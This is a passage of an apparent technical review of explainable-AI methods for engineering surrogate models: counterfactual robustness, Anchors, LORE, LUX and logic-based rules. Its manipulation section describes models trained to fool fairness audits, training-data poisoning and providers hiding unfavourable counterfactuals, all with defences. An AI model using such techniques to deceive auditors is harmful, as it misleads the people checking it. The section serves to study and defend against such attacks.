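People who look at many similar cases face a related problem, because each case may come with a different counterfactual. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, developed a method after dairy farmers asked for common explanations of disease predictions for similar cows. The method generates a counterfactual for each case in a group, identifies the features that change most often, and then looks for one set of values for those features that changes the prediction for as many cases as possible. In a study with 207 people, these group counterfactuals modestly improved understanding compared with separate ones. The shared values may still not change the prediction for some cases, and others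 might have needed only a smaller change.

### Retraining and manufacturing tolerance

The regions that Maragno and colleagues compute keep a counterfactual valid when the shop makes the part slightly thin, but do not protect it when the developer retrains the surrogate. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which model updates invalidated existing counterfactuals, as well as evidence that a counterfactual for one model may fail on another that is equally good.

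A design x′ withstands both tolerance and retraining if

f(x′ + δ) ≥ y* + ε for every deviation δ within the manufacturing tolerance

As before, f is the surrogate and y* is the required prediction, and ε is the largest drop in the prediction that retraining would cause for any of these designs.

With the one-input toy surrogate, s = 0.4 + 0.8t, a 1.375 mm wall gives exactly 1.5. If the wall may come out 0.1 mm too thin and retraining may lower predictions by up to 0.04, the builder has to plan for 1.525 mm. The thinnest wall would then be 1.425 mm, for which the current surrogate predicts 1.54 and the retrained one at least 1.50. Of the extra 0.15 mm, 0.10 mm covers the tolerance and 0.05 mm covers retraining. On a steel down tube 32 mm across and 600 mm long, the extra thickness adds about 65 g.

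The tolerance is usually on the drawing, but nobody knows ε in advance. An engineer can estimate it by training several surrogates on different random samples of the same data and comparing their predictions for x′. New physical tests may shift the predictions by more than this estimate. If they show that the old surrogate overestimated strength, the counterfactual should fail, and that failure is useful information as long as someone reruns old counterfactuals after each update.

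### Distance and cost

Suppose a frame uses a tube with a 0.9 mm wall, and the supplier also stocks a 1.2 mm version. A counterfactual with a 1.05 mm wall is half as far from the original as one with a 1.2 mm wall, but the tube would cost more because it needs a special order.

The Gower distance that MCD uses can be wrong by a larger amount. A switch from steel to titanium adds 1/37 to the distance, less than the 1.5/37 added by changing the wall thicknesses of five steel tubes by 30% of their range.

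Two reasonable measures can also rank the same counterfactuals differently. Hinns and colleagues give the example of an imaginary loan applicant who earns €25,000. One counterfactual raises her income by €3,000 and changes her gender. Another raises her income by €1,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. The first is better by the number of changed features (two against three), but the second is narrowly better by straight-line distance after rescaling (1.025 against 1.044).

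Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that showed which distance measure matches what people consider close. Only 21% of the methods they surveyed had been tested on users. In one of the few relevant series of experiments, people preferred explanations with two or three changes to those with only one, contrary to the usual assumption that fewer changes are better.

An estimate of the money or hours a change would take would be more useful to the builder than a generic distance, and Regenwetter and colleagues note that MCD could treat predicted cost as another requirement. Someone would have to build the estimate, and it would differ between workshops, since a workshop that already welds titanium pays mainly for the metal. A cheap or quick change can also take a design far from the training data, so the search still needs a separate measure of closeness to known designs.

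### A claim about the model, read as a claim about the part

Suppose maintenance crews bolt reinforcing plates onto brackets that have begun to crack. In the records, the reinforced brackets fail sooner than the others because they were already damaged. A model trained on these records predicts that one reinforced bracket will last 8 years. The counterfactual explanation is, "Without the plate, the predicted life would be 12 years." This accurately describes the model, but removing the plate would shorten the bracket's life.

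The terminology makes this mistake easier. Regenwetter and colleagues introduce counterfactuals as a tool for investigating causality, but Slack and colleagues caution in a footnote that the word has a different meaning in causal inference, the study of how to establish cause and effect from data. In that field, a counterfactual describes what would happen in the world if someone made the change, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes only what the model would output for a changed input.

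The risk that a counterfactual explanation misleads depends partly on how the data were produced. The wall thicknesses in the FRAMED bicycle data are random, so a thick down tube there does not tend to come with other good features. Builders choose the dimensions of their own designs together, so a dimension taken from those designs can be correlated with other good features.

Writing "the model would predict" instead of "the frame would have" makes the claim accurate, but a hurried reader may not notice the difference. Changing only the recommended dimension and rerunning the simulation is a stronger check, because the simulation calculates the effect of that change from physical equations. The simulation can still miss causes that nobody modelled, such as welding heat weakening a tube.

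### Manipulation

One way to make counterfactuals mislead deliberately is to train the model for it, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2021. Many methods start at the original input and improve the counterfactual in small steps, so they can stop at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The researchers trained neural networks so that a search from the original input ended at a distant counterfactual, while a search from a slightly altered input ended at a close one. In one loan example, the alteration changed a man's age by half a year.

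The experiments aimed to show that a model could be rigged to pass a fairness audit. On data about crime in US communities, using the algorithm of Wachter and colleagues, the average distance to a favourable prediction was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for everyone else, so the model looked fair. After the secret alteration, the distance for everyone else fell to 1.8, a factor of about 20. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an unmanipulated model. With three other algorithms and a second dataset, the distance fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.5.

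Slack and colleagues tested defences. Adding random noise to the starting point cut the twentyfold advantage to 1.2 times, but the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Searching over fewer features also helped, as did using a much smaller model, although that model was less accurate. They tested only neural networks. An engineer can check for the same instability by changing each dimension of the original frame by a hundredth of a millimetre and repeating the search. Very different answers are a warning sign, even if nobody manipulated the model.

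Later work needed less control over the model. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, added a few realistic but harmful records to the training data. Their method requires access only to the model's predictions and counterfactuals. Suppose a model gives each tube the result of the most similar tube in its data, which holds a 1.0 mm tube that failed and a 1.4 mm tube that passed. The boundary between failing and passing is halfway, at 1.2 mm. One false record of a failure at 1.2 mm moves the boundary to 1.3 mm, so the smallest sufficient change for the 1.0 mm tube grows from 0.2 to 0.3 mm. Firms that pool test results would be exposed to this attack.

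Hinns and colleagues considered a provider who changes neither the model nor the data but chooses which counterfactual to show. In their example, a lender tells a rejected woman to earn €10,000 more and work two more years, and withholds the simpler counterfactual that the model would have accepted the same application from a man. A software vendor could similarly show an engineer that changing the wall thickness alters the predicted strength, and hide that changing the supplier's name does too.

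Such selection is hard to detect. In one test, the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, though eight of the first 100 revealed the deception. A provider can also inspect the results first and then announce whichever distance measure favours the answer it prefers. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than later detection. An engineering firm could require its supplier to fix the distance measure, the random seeds and the number of results before the search begins. This would still not reveal earlier searches that the supplier had run and discarded.

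### Counterfactuals that language models write

An engineer may ask a language model whether a design is acceptable, and then what would have changed its answer. The model can write a fluent counterfactual without running any search. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three simple tasks, such as predicting whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run every input through the model and find the true nearest counterfactual. They then gave each counterfactual the model had written back to it in a fresh conversation to see whether its answer changed.

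When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the edits usually changed the answer but were much too large. OpenAI's o3 changed the answer every time, but on the house task it overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 42% of the span of the data. To make a house expensive, it often set every feature to its maximum. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals were the nearest available.

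When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models made edits that were too small. On the income task, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the share that matched the nearest counterfactual rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Poor arithmetic does not explain this, since o3 made no errors in a separate test of comparing distances. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of one model's reasoning traces and found that the model wrote about the decision as if another system had made it, and never tried to predict its own answer. Explicitly telling it to predict its answer raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

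In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models to edit film reviews and short factual passages just enough to change the models' own classifications. The share of successful edits ranged from 3% for the smallest model to about 96%, and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The edited texts stayed fairly close to the originals, but the researchers did not know the smallest edit that would have worked, so they could not tell whether the edits were minimal. Asking a model to list the decisive words first usually produced smaller edits that better matched the words people had marked as important, but did not consistently make more edits succeed.

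Design questions are probably more like the numerical tasks of Mayne and colleagues, where the model has to find a threshold, than like film reviews, where replacing "dull" with "engaging" may be enough. Both teams tested models weaker than the best now available, so the exact rates may be out of date.

Self-explanations can still help people predict a model's answers to altered questions, according to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. An engineer can also test a counterfactual the model has written. If the model claims that it would accept a 2.0 mm wall, the engineer can ask about 2.0 mm in a fresh conversation, then about 1.8 mm and 1.6 mm, until the answer changes.

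## How are rule-based explanations extracted from a model?

An expert system is a program that reasons with if-then rules written by human specialists. In the 1980s, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the components for each customer's order. An expert system can explain a conclusion by listing the rules it applied. The list is faithful because the program did nothing but apply those rules, even if a specialist may have written a bad one. Bobek and Nalepa (2024), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, trace explainable AI back to the years when expert systems were the most successful kind of AI.

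Extraction methods fit rules to a trained surrogate model, because the model itself contains none. A neural network, for instance, calculates a bicycle frame's safety factor from 37 features using thousands of learned numbers. The fitted rules may disagree with the model, and the Anchors method estimates how often by sampling. LORE and LUX read rules from a small decision tree that imitates the model. Logic-based methods prove that a rule has no exceptions, but they need much more computation.

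### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a rule that fits the case in question and makes the model's output almost certain, whatever the other features are. Two numbers describe any such rule A:

- **Rule precision** is the share of cases meeting A's conditions for which the model gives the output that A states.
- **Rule coverage** is the share of all cases that meet A's conditions.

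The method looks for the rule that solves

maximise coverage(A), subject to P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the precision target. Running the model on every possible case is impossible, so the method estimates precision from a sample, and δ is the accepted risk that a rule falls short of the target. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ at 0.95 and δ at 0.05.

Anchors checks whether two outputs are the same, so the engineer first has to turn a predicted safety factor into a pass or a fail, such as "at least 1.5". Numerical features also have to be divided into bins, whose edges set the thresholds in conditions such as "wall at least 2.2 mm". The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, warns that binning can create arbitrary thresholds.

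The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which every case meets.
2. Make a list of longer rules by adding one condition at a time. Each condition must be true of the case in question.
3. Estimate the precision of each rule on altered cases. For tabular data, the program picks random records from a dataset, changes the features in the rule to meet its conditions, and runs the model on the results.
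4. Keep the ten rules with the highest estimated precision and extend each by another condition.
5. Stop when no extension could have wider coverage than the best rule found so far that meets the target, and return that rule.

Step 3 takes most of the computing time, so the program does not sample every rule equally. To find the most precise rule, it samples from the one that currently looks best and the other rule that could still turn out to be best. It stops when the second rule could be only slightly better than the first. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) describes how to save time by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

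The table shows part of a hypothetical rule search for one of the steel frames that MCD recommended. The frame has a 2.44 mm down-tube wall and a predicted safety factor of 2.05. The precision target is 0.90, and the precision and coverage figures are invented.

| Conditions | Precision for "at least 1.5" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 100% |
| Steel | 0.30 | 45% |
| Down-tube wall at least 2.2 mm | 0.80 | 20% |
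| Down-tube wall at least 2.2 mm, chain-stay wall at least 1.0 mm | 0.96 | 5% |
| Down-tube wall at least 2.2 mm, steel | 0.95 | 8% |

The last two rules both meet the target, and the search returns the steel rule because its coverage is wider. Steel does not change the precision on its own, but raises it from 0.80 to 0.95 when the down tube is thick. Anchors keeps ten rules at a time because a search that kept only one could not undo a poor early choice. Anchors still examines only some of the possible rules, so it may miss the one with the widest coverage.

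Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on data about income, reoffending and loan repayment, using three kinds of model for each. They found anchors for one set of cases and applied them to another. When a new case met an anchor's conditions, the model gave the stated output between 93.4% and 99.7% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and model. An anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of cases on average, so a single anchor may describe very little of a model's behaviour. A set of ten anchors, chosen to cover as many cases as possible, covered about half of the cases in the reoffending data.

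In a user study, 26 students predicted a model's outputs after seeing either anchors or LIME's feature scores, and could answer "I don't know". On the income data, all the predictions students made after one anchor were correct, compared with 68.3% after one LIME explanation. But students with an anchor attempted only 43.1% of the cases, against 89.2% with LIME, apparently because they could see when the anchor did not apply. After a second explanation, accuracy on the income data was similar (87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME). On the reoffending data, accuracy was 97.8% with anchors and 98.1% with LIME after one explanation, and 95.8% and 72.9% after two. The students were not asked whether the model's outputs were right.

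Anchors have more conditions and cover fewer cases when a prediction is close to the threshold. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' income examples, the model's answer had a probability of only 0.57, and the anchor included nine of the person's twelve features. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), which applies Anchors in astronomy, describes the same difficulty. A frame with a predicted safety factor of 1.58 and a requirement of 1.5 would probably get a rule of this kind. The builder could still learn from it that almost any change could reverse the prediction. Anchors for different cases can also conflict, as *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found on all three of the original datasets.

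### What one rule supports

Suppose the builder receives the rule from the imaginary search:

*If the frame is steel and the down-tube wall is at least 2.2 mm, then the predicted safety factor is at least 1.5.*

The program sampled 200 frames that meet the conditions, and the surrogate predicted at least 1.5 for 190 of them. The estimated precision is 190/200 = 0.95. Its standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.015

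so the true precision is probably between 0.92 and 0.98. This is enough for a target of 0.90. With a target of 0.95, the program would have to keep sampling until the whole range of plausible values lay above or below the target. Of 4,500 known frames, 360 meet the conditions, which gives a coverage of 8%.

The builder may conclude that the surrogate predicts at least 1.5 for about 95% of frames that meet the two conditions and resemble those sampled. Without the conditions the figure is 30%, so they are very informative about the surrogate's predictions. If the surrogate predicted at least 1.5 for 94% of all frames, a rule with the same precision of 0.95 would add almost no information.

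The 95% is not the probability that the recommended frame is strong enough. The builder already knows the surrogate's prediction for that frame, and the prediction may be wrong. But the 360 known frames already have simulated safety factors, so the builder can count how many of them reach 1.5. If only 306 do, the rule holds for 85% of them in simulation. Some of the gap between 95% and 85% would come from errors in the surrogate. The rest could arise because the 200 sampled frames are known frames with a new material and wall thickness, while the 360 are unaltered.

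Steel frames with thinner down tubes may also pass, because the rule's conditions are nearly sufficient but may not be necessary. The rule does not apply to the other 92% of known frames. The prediction does not necessarily change at 2.2 mm, since that value may only be the edge of a bin.

Thickening an existing steel frame's down tube to 2.2 mm does not guarantee that the frame will pass, because it could be one of the 5% of exceptions. Running the surrogate on the changed frame takes a fraction of a second and gives the prediction directly.

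### Rules from a small decision tree

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE, which trains a small decision tree to imitate the model near one case. Researchers often call such a tree a "surrogate", but Palar and colleagues use the word only for models that imitate a simulation.

LORE first generates about 1,000 artificial cases close to the one in question, using a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the original and mixes and mutates them for ten rounds. One run favours cases for which the model gives the same output, and another favours cases with a different output. For the first run, the score of a candidate z is

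1 if the outputs match (otherwise 0) + (1 − distance from the original) − 1 if z is identical to the original

The second run instead rewards cases with a different output. Together, the two runs produce many cases on both sides of the point where the model's output changes. LORE then trains a decision tree on these cases to predict the model's outputs.

Suppose the builder has a steel frame with a 1.8 mm down-tube wall, 0.8 mm chain-stay walls and a 0.7 mm top-tube wall. The surrogate predicts a safety factor below 1.5. An invented tree for this frame has five paths:

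| Path through the tree | Tree's output | Conditions the frame does not meet |
|---|---|---|
| Down tube below 2.2 mm, chain stays below 1.0 mm | Below 1.5 | 0 |
| Down tube below 2.2 mm, chain stays at least 1.0 mm | At least 1.5 | 1 |
| Down tube at least 2.2 mm, steel | At least 1.5 | 1 |
| Down tube at least 2.2 mm, not steel, top tube below 1.0 mm | Below 1.5 | 2 |
| Down tube at least 2.2 mm, not steel, top tube at least 1.0 mm | At least 1.5 | 3 |

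The frame follows the top path, which gives the rule "if the down tube is below 2.2 mm and the chain stays are below 1.0 mm, the predicted safety factor is below 1.5." LORE also extracts counterfactual rules from the same tree. It takes the paths that end in the other output and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the frame does not meet. Two paths remain here, so the builder can thicken either the chain stays to 1.0 mm or the down tube to 2.2 mm. Anchors has no equivalent step. LORE also does not need bins, because fitting the tree sets the thresholds.

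These counterfactuals come from the tree, and the surrogate may predict different outcomes for them. In LORE's tests on data about income, reoffending and credit, the tree matched the model for 96.2% of the cases being explained but only 58.8% of the counterfactual cases. This is probably partly because each counterfactual case lies right at one of the tree's thresholds, where a small error in the threshold changes the answer. The builder should therefore run the surrogate on both suggested frames before relying on either.

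The artificial cases can also cause problems. Bobek and Nalepa found that the trees contain "phantom branches", paths that no real case follows, which could lead to a counterfactual frame unlike anything a builder would make. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, add that two equally reasonable choices of neighbourhood can produce different rules for the same case.

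LUX, which Bobek and Nalepa developed in response, builds its neighbourhood mostly from real data. It takes the nearest cases of each class and adds any dense cluster of data that overlaps with them. It creates artificial cases only where the classes are unbalanced or the model's predictions are uncertain. When LUX grows the tree, it multiplies the usual measure of split quality by the feature's SHAP importance, so the tree tends to use features that influence the model's predictions. For a counterfactual, it can return a real case from another branch instead of an artificial one.

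Bobek and Nalepa compared LUX with LORE and Anchors on 13 public datasets. The three methods' rules did not differ significantly in how closely they matched the model in their own regions. LUX's rules were slightly shorter, averaging 3.4 features, compared with 3.6 for LORE and 3.8 for Anchors. Its trees matched the model much better outside the region of a single rule, which matters for counterfactuals. In a test with 15 features, 1% of LUX's branches were phantoms, compared with 18% of LORE's. Because LUX stays near real data, it has little data to use when a recommended frame is unlike any known one.

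LUX can also split on two features at once. One of its rules contains the condition "x2 < 1.00 * x1 + 12.36", which Bobek and Nalepa admit is hard to understand as text. They therefore plot such splits as lines on a chart. In a trial with 19 people, those who saw the charts did about as well as those who saw only the text.

Tests of how repeatable the rules are have given conflicting results. LORE's developers ran LORE and Anchors ten times on the same case, and the features LORE named varied less between runs. Bobek and Nalepa ran a similar test on artificial data with 4 to 18 features, and Anchors was more consistent in 12 of the 15 settings. An engineer can check repeatability for a particular surrogate by generating the same explanation several times.

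### Rules without exceptions

The rules from Anchors, LORE and LUX can all have exceptions that no sample included. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the definition as a logical formula. Let v be the case in question, κ the model's pass-or-fail output, and X a set of features. X guarantees the output if

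for every possible x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

X is an abductive explanation if this is true and stops being true when any feature is removed from X.

A contrastive explanation is the counterpart. It is a minimal set of features Y that can change the output while all the others stay as they are:

for some possible x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

It resembles a counterfactual explanation, but it lists only which features to change. The list is minimal in that every feature in it is needed, though the change itself may be large.

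To see how the two fit together, add a third input to the toy surrogate, the wall thickness u of the seat stays, which run from the seat to the rear wheel:

s = 0.1 + 0.8t + 0.5c + 0.5u

As before, t and c are the wall thicknesses of the down tube and chain stay. The frame has t = 1.2 mm, c = 1.0 mm and u = 1.0 mm, so s = 2.06, which passes the requirement of 1.5. No wall can be thinner than 0.4 mm, and for each set of fixed walls, the worst case is when all the others are 0.4 mm thick.

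| Walls that stay fixed | Lowest possible prediction | Pass guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Down tube and chain stays | 1.76 | Yes |
| Down tube and seat stays | 1.76 | Yes |
| Chain stays and seat stays | 1.42 | No |
| Down tube only | 1.46 | No |

The frame therefore has two abductive explanations, {down tube, chain stays} and {down tube, seat stays}. It also has two contrastive explanations. Thinning the down tube alone can make the frame fail, and so can thinning both pairs of stays together.

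Each abductive explanation contains at least one wall from each contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the walls in some contrastive explanation would be free to change, and the frame could fail. The relationship also holds in the other direction, and *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves it in general. Anyone who has all the explanations of one kind can work out all of the other kind without running the model again. The builder can use a contrastive explanation to see which changes could alter the prediction, and an abductive explanation to see which dimensions are enough to check on the finished frame.

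Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, set out the usual algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to release them one at a time. After each release, a solver searches for any combination of the free features that changes the output. If none exists, the feature stays free. If one does, the algorithm fixes the feature again. For the toy frame:

1. Release the seat stays. The worst case is 1.76, so they stay free.
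2. Release the chain stays too. The worst case is 1.46, so fix them again.
3. Release the down tube. With the seat stays still free, the worst case is 1.12, so fix it again.

The result is {down tube, chain stays}. If the algorithm had released the chain stays first, it would have found the other explanation.

In this form, the explanation requires exact values, such as a down-tube wall of 1.2 mm. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) describes how to widen them into ranges. If the chain stays are 1.0 mm thick, a down tube of 0.875 mm or more is enough for the toy surrogate to predict at least 1.5, even with the thinnest seat stays. The result is a rule like one from Anchors, but without exceptions. The order in which the ranges are widened again matters, because widening the chain-stay range first would use up the margin that allowed a thinner down tube.

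Providing the guarantee for a neural network takes a lot of computation. The algorithm runs one search per feature, so a frame with 37 features requires 37 searches. Each search is NP-complete, like the search for a counterfactual. Finding the shortest abductive explanation is even harder, as *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) explains.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation needed by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, while tracking the error this introduces. Any set of features that guarantees the smaller network's output also guarantees the original's. The resulting explanation may be longer than necessary, so they gradually enlarge the network until the explanation can shrink no further. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small networks, but notes that the solvers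 still work well only for certain simple network designs. Another method, in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), needs one search per explanation rather than one per feature, though its running time rises more steeply as networks get deeper. The paper tests the method on images of 100 to 2,500 pixels, so 37 features should be manageable if the surrogate is small.

Logic-based methods also need the model's internal structure in a form that a solver can read. A builder who uses a vendor's tool over the internet can run Anchors or LORE, which need only the tool's outputs, but not a logic-based method.

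A guaranteed rule may need more conditions than an approximate one, as *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) notes about Anchors. The proof must hold for every combination of values, including frames that can't be welded, so one unrealistic exception is enough to add a condition. Many researchers therefore let the free features vary only within a set distance of the original. For a frame, this could be the manufacturing tolerance. The explanation would then show which walls the shop has to make exactly to size and which can vary within tolerance. Bassan and colleagues also adapt the definition to continuous outputs by requiring that the prediction change by no more than a chosen amount.

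When Bassan and colleagues checked explanations from faster, approximate methods, most did not guarantee the output. A rule with a precision of 0.95 can still be useful, since that figure already allows for exceptions. The difference between such a rule and a guarantee matters most when one exception could injure someone, although even a guarantee covers only the surrogate's prediction.

### Rule lists and trees as the model

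An engineer can train a model that consists of rules, rather than fit rules to a complex model. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules, and the first one that applies decides the output. Each path through a decision tree can also be written as a rule. The rules are the model's reasoning, as in an expert system, but an algorithm learns them from data.

A rule from a list can still mislead a reader who takes it on its own. Consider an invented list for bicycle frames:

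1. If the down-tube wall is below 0.8 mm, predict fail.
2. Otherwise, if the frame is steel, predict pass.
3. Otherwise, if the down-tube wall is at least 1.5 mm, predict pass.
4. Otherwise, predict fail.

The second rule determines the output for a steel frame with a 2.0 mm wall, but the only abductive explanation is the wall thickness. The material does not matter here, because a titanium frame with the same wall would also pass under the third rule. "Steel frames pass" would be a false summary, because steel frames with very thin walls fail.

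Paths through decision trees can also contain unnecessary conditions. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* gives an example from noughts and crosses in which a path has five conditions, but two of them are enough to guarantee the output. The survey cites a proof that the number of unnecessary conditions can grow without limit as the number of features increases, and concludes that even readable models need explaining. However, the conditions on a path are always sufficient for the model's output, which Anchors does not guarantee. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) shows how to compute abductive and contrastive explanations for rule lists.

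The larger drawback of using a readable model is lower accuracy, as with the single decision tree on the FRAMED bicycle data. A readable model is the better choice when it is nearly as accurate as a complex one, because nobody has to check whether the rules match the model.

### Evidence for engineering use

Bobek and Mozolewski point out that engineers already reason with rules at work, so the format is familiar. With XCON, a manufacturer ran part of its business on explicit rules. The evidence for extracted rules comes mainly from outside engineering. Anchors and LORE were originally tested on tables about people's income, credit and reoffending, and Anchors was also tried on text and images. LUX was tested on 13 datasets, covering subjects such as cancer, wine and bank marketing. None of these tests involved a surrogate model of a part.

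Their scores may not carry over to bicycle frames. The rules depend on the minimum safety factor the engineer accepts, and raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 could change all of them. Anchors also changes some features of a record while keeping the rest, which can produce frames whose parts do not fit together. An engineering firm can test the rules on its own data by extracting them from one set of simulated designs and counting how often they hold on another, first for the surrogate's predictions and then for the simulated results.

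## When do rule-based explanations mislead?

A local rule describes how a model behaves near one design, but most methods leave this neighbourhood out of the rule's text. Bobek and Mozolewski warn that the rule then looks as if it holds everywhere, so readers may apply it to designs where it is false. They would ideally show the neighbourhood next to the rule, but think this is rarely feasible when a design has many features.

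### Two faithful rules that contradict each other

The two-input toy surrogate is s = 0.2 + 0.8t + 0.5c, where t and c are the wall thicknesses of the down tube and chain stays. A builder asks for a rule for each of two similar frames. The method derives each rule from frames whose wall thicknesses are within 0.1 mm of the original frame's.

| Frame | Down tube (mm) | Chain stays (mm) | Predicted safety factor | Rule |
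|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.59 | If the down tube is at least 1.25 mm, the prediction is at least 1.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | If the chain stays are at most 0.5 mm, the prediction is below 1.5 |

Neither rule has an exception in its own neighbourhood. The builder's next frame has a 1.3 mm down tube and 0.5 mm chain stays, so both rules apply to it and give opposite answers. The surrogate predicts 1.49, so rule A is wrong. If the builder thickens the down tube to 1.5 mm, the prediction rises to 1.65 and rule B is wrong. Rule A works only with fairly thick chain stays, but all the frames near A had them, so the method left chain stays out of the rule.

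Chance also produces different rules for similar designs. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, took 100 cases from each of three datasets and made 50 copies of each case, with changes too small to alter the prediction. Anchors gave an average of about 7 to 14 different rules per case, depending on the dataset, while their own method gave 1.1 to 1.5. On the reoffending data, Anchors gave an average of seven rules even when the copies were identical. Bobek and Nalepa attribute this variation to the random generation of data. Fixing the random seed would make Anchors repeat the same rule for identical copies, but that rule would be no better than the others it could have given.

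Some contradictions are unavoidable if the rules come from a sample of cases. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) proves that no method can always find a rule for every case, leave out every condition the sample does not require, and keep the rules consistent with one another. Suppose a sample contains only a steel frame with thick stays, which passes, and a titanium frame with thin stays, which fails. "Steel frames pass" and "frames with thin stays fail" both fit the sample, but they contradict each other for a steel frame with thin stays. The paper also describes methods that always give consistent rules, but these rules include some unnecessary conditions. Rules that hold for every possible input cannot contradict each other either, because the model would then have to give the same design two outputs.

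*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that a reader who notices a contradiction may be confused and reject the explanation. A builder who does this might also reject a sound recommendation.

### Measuring and reducing contradictions

Bobek and Mozolewski developed a score for contradictions between local rules. For a design i, let N be the k most similar designs in the data, and let Cᵢ be all the designs in the data that meet the conditions of i's rule. The overlap between the rules for designs i and j is

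J = |Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ ∩ N| / |(Cᵢ ∪ Cⱼ) ∩ N|

This is the number of nearby designs that meet both rules, divided by the number that meet at least one. The two rules contradict each other if they state different outputs and J is at least a threshold τ, which the researchers set at 0.01. The strength of the disagreement is

J × (0.5 + 0.3F + 0.2P)

F measures how much the two rules' features overlap. P rises as the rules' confidence levels diverge and falls when a rule's confidence is low. The bracket always lies between 0.5 and 1, so F has the most influence. A rule's final score is its average disagreement with the rules of the k neighbours, counting zero for each neighbour whose rule does not contradict it.

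The score can be low even when several neighbours' rules directly contradict the frame's rule. For example, suppose that 12 of a frame's 20 neighbours meet at least one of two contradictory rules, and 2 meet both. J is then 2/12, or about 0.17. If the rules share no features and P is zero, their disagreement is about 0.08. If three of the 20 neighbours have rules that disagree this much with the frame's rule, and the other 17 have none that contradict it, the score is only 0.0125.

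To repair a rule that is too general, the method takes the nearby designs where that rule conflicts with another and finds the single feature and threshold that best separate the conflicting predictions. It then adds this condition to the rule. The repaired rule must still cover the design it explains. Suppose the best split in the toy example is a down tube of 1.35 mm. Adding "at least 1.35 mm" to rule A would exclude frame A itself, whose down tube is 1.3 mm. Adding "below 1.35 mm" to rule B is allowed and removes the false claim about the frame with a 1.5 mm down tube. But the frame with a 1.3 mm down tube and 0.5 mm chain stays still meets the conditions of both rules.

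The researchers tested the method with LUX on six benchmark datasets on subjects such as breast cancer, wine and credit, but not engineering design. Across 1,350 configurations with different neighbourhood settings, the contradiction score fell by 10.58% on average. The mean score fell from 0.0254 to 0.0230, so about nine-tenths of the measured contradiction remained. The sonar dataset started with the most contradiction and improved the least, by 5.68%. Even after the repair, its score of 0.0540 was more than twice the starting score of any other dataset.

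The repair barely changed the rules' accuracy. Their F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, rose from 0.748 to 0.749. Bobek and Mozolewski call this "predictive fidelity", but they compared the rules with the true labels, not with the model's outputs, so the result doesn't show whether the repaired rules describe the model better. They also combined the rules by a weighted vote, which can hide contradictions that an engineer reading one rule at a time would notice.

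The score counts conflicts only for designs in the data, so it excludes conflicts over frames that don't exist. But a recommended frame may be unlike any known frame, and the score would then miss a conflict there. The builder can check for one by listing the rules of similar frames that the new frame also meets. If those rules disagree, the surrogate's prediction for the new frame shows which ones are wrong about the model.

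### Frames that nobody could build

Anchors estimates a rule's precision on altered frames, and the estimate can be wrong if some of those frames are impossible to build. In the earlier example, 190 of 200 sampled frames passed, a precision of 0.95. But 120 of the 200 might have tubes that cut through each other. If the surrogate passes all 120, the ten failures are all among the 80 buildable frames, where the precision is then 70/80, or 0.875. It would be 1 if all ten failures were among the impossible frames.

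*GANchors* (2019) describes the same problem with images. Anchors lays parts of one picture over another, and the results look unlike any real picture. The researchers do not trust explanations based on such pictures, so they generate the altered images with a neural network trained on real ones. A similar network for bicycle frames would need enough frames to learn from. It would be simpler to run geometry checks on the sampled frames, discard those that fail, and recalculate the precision.

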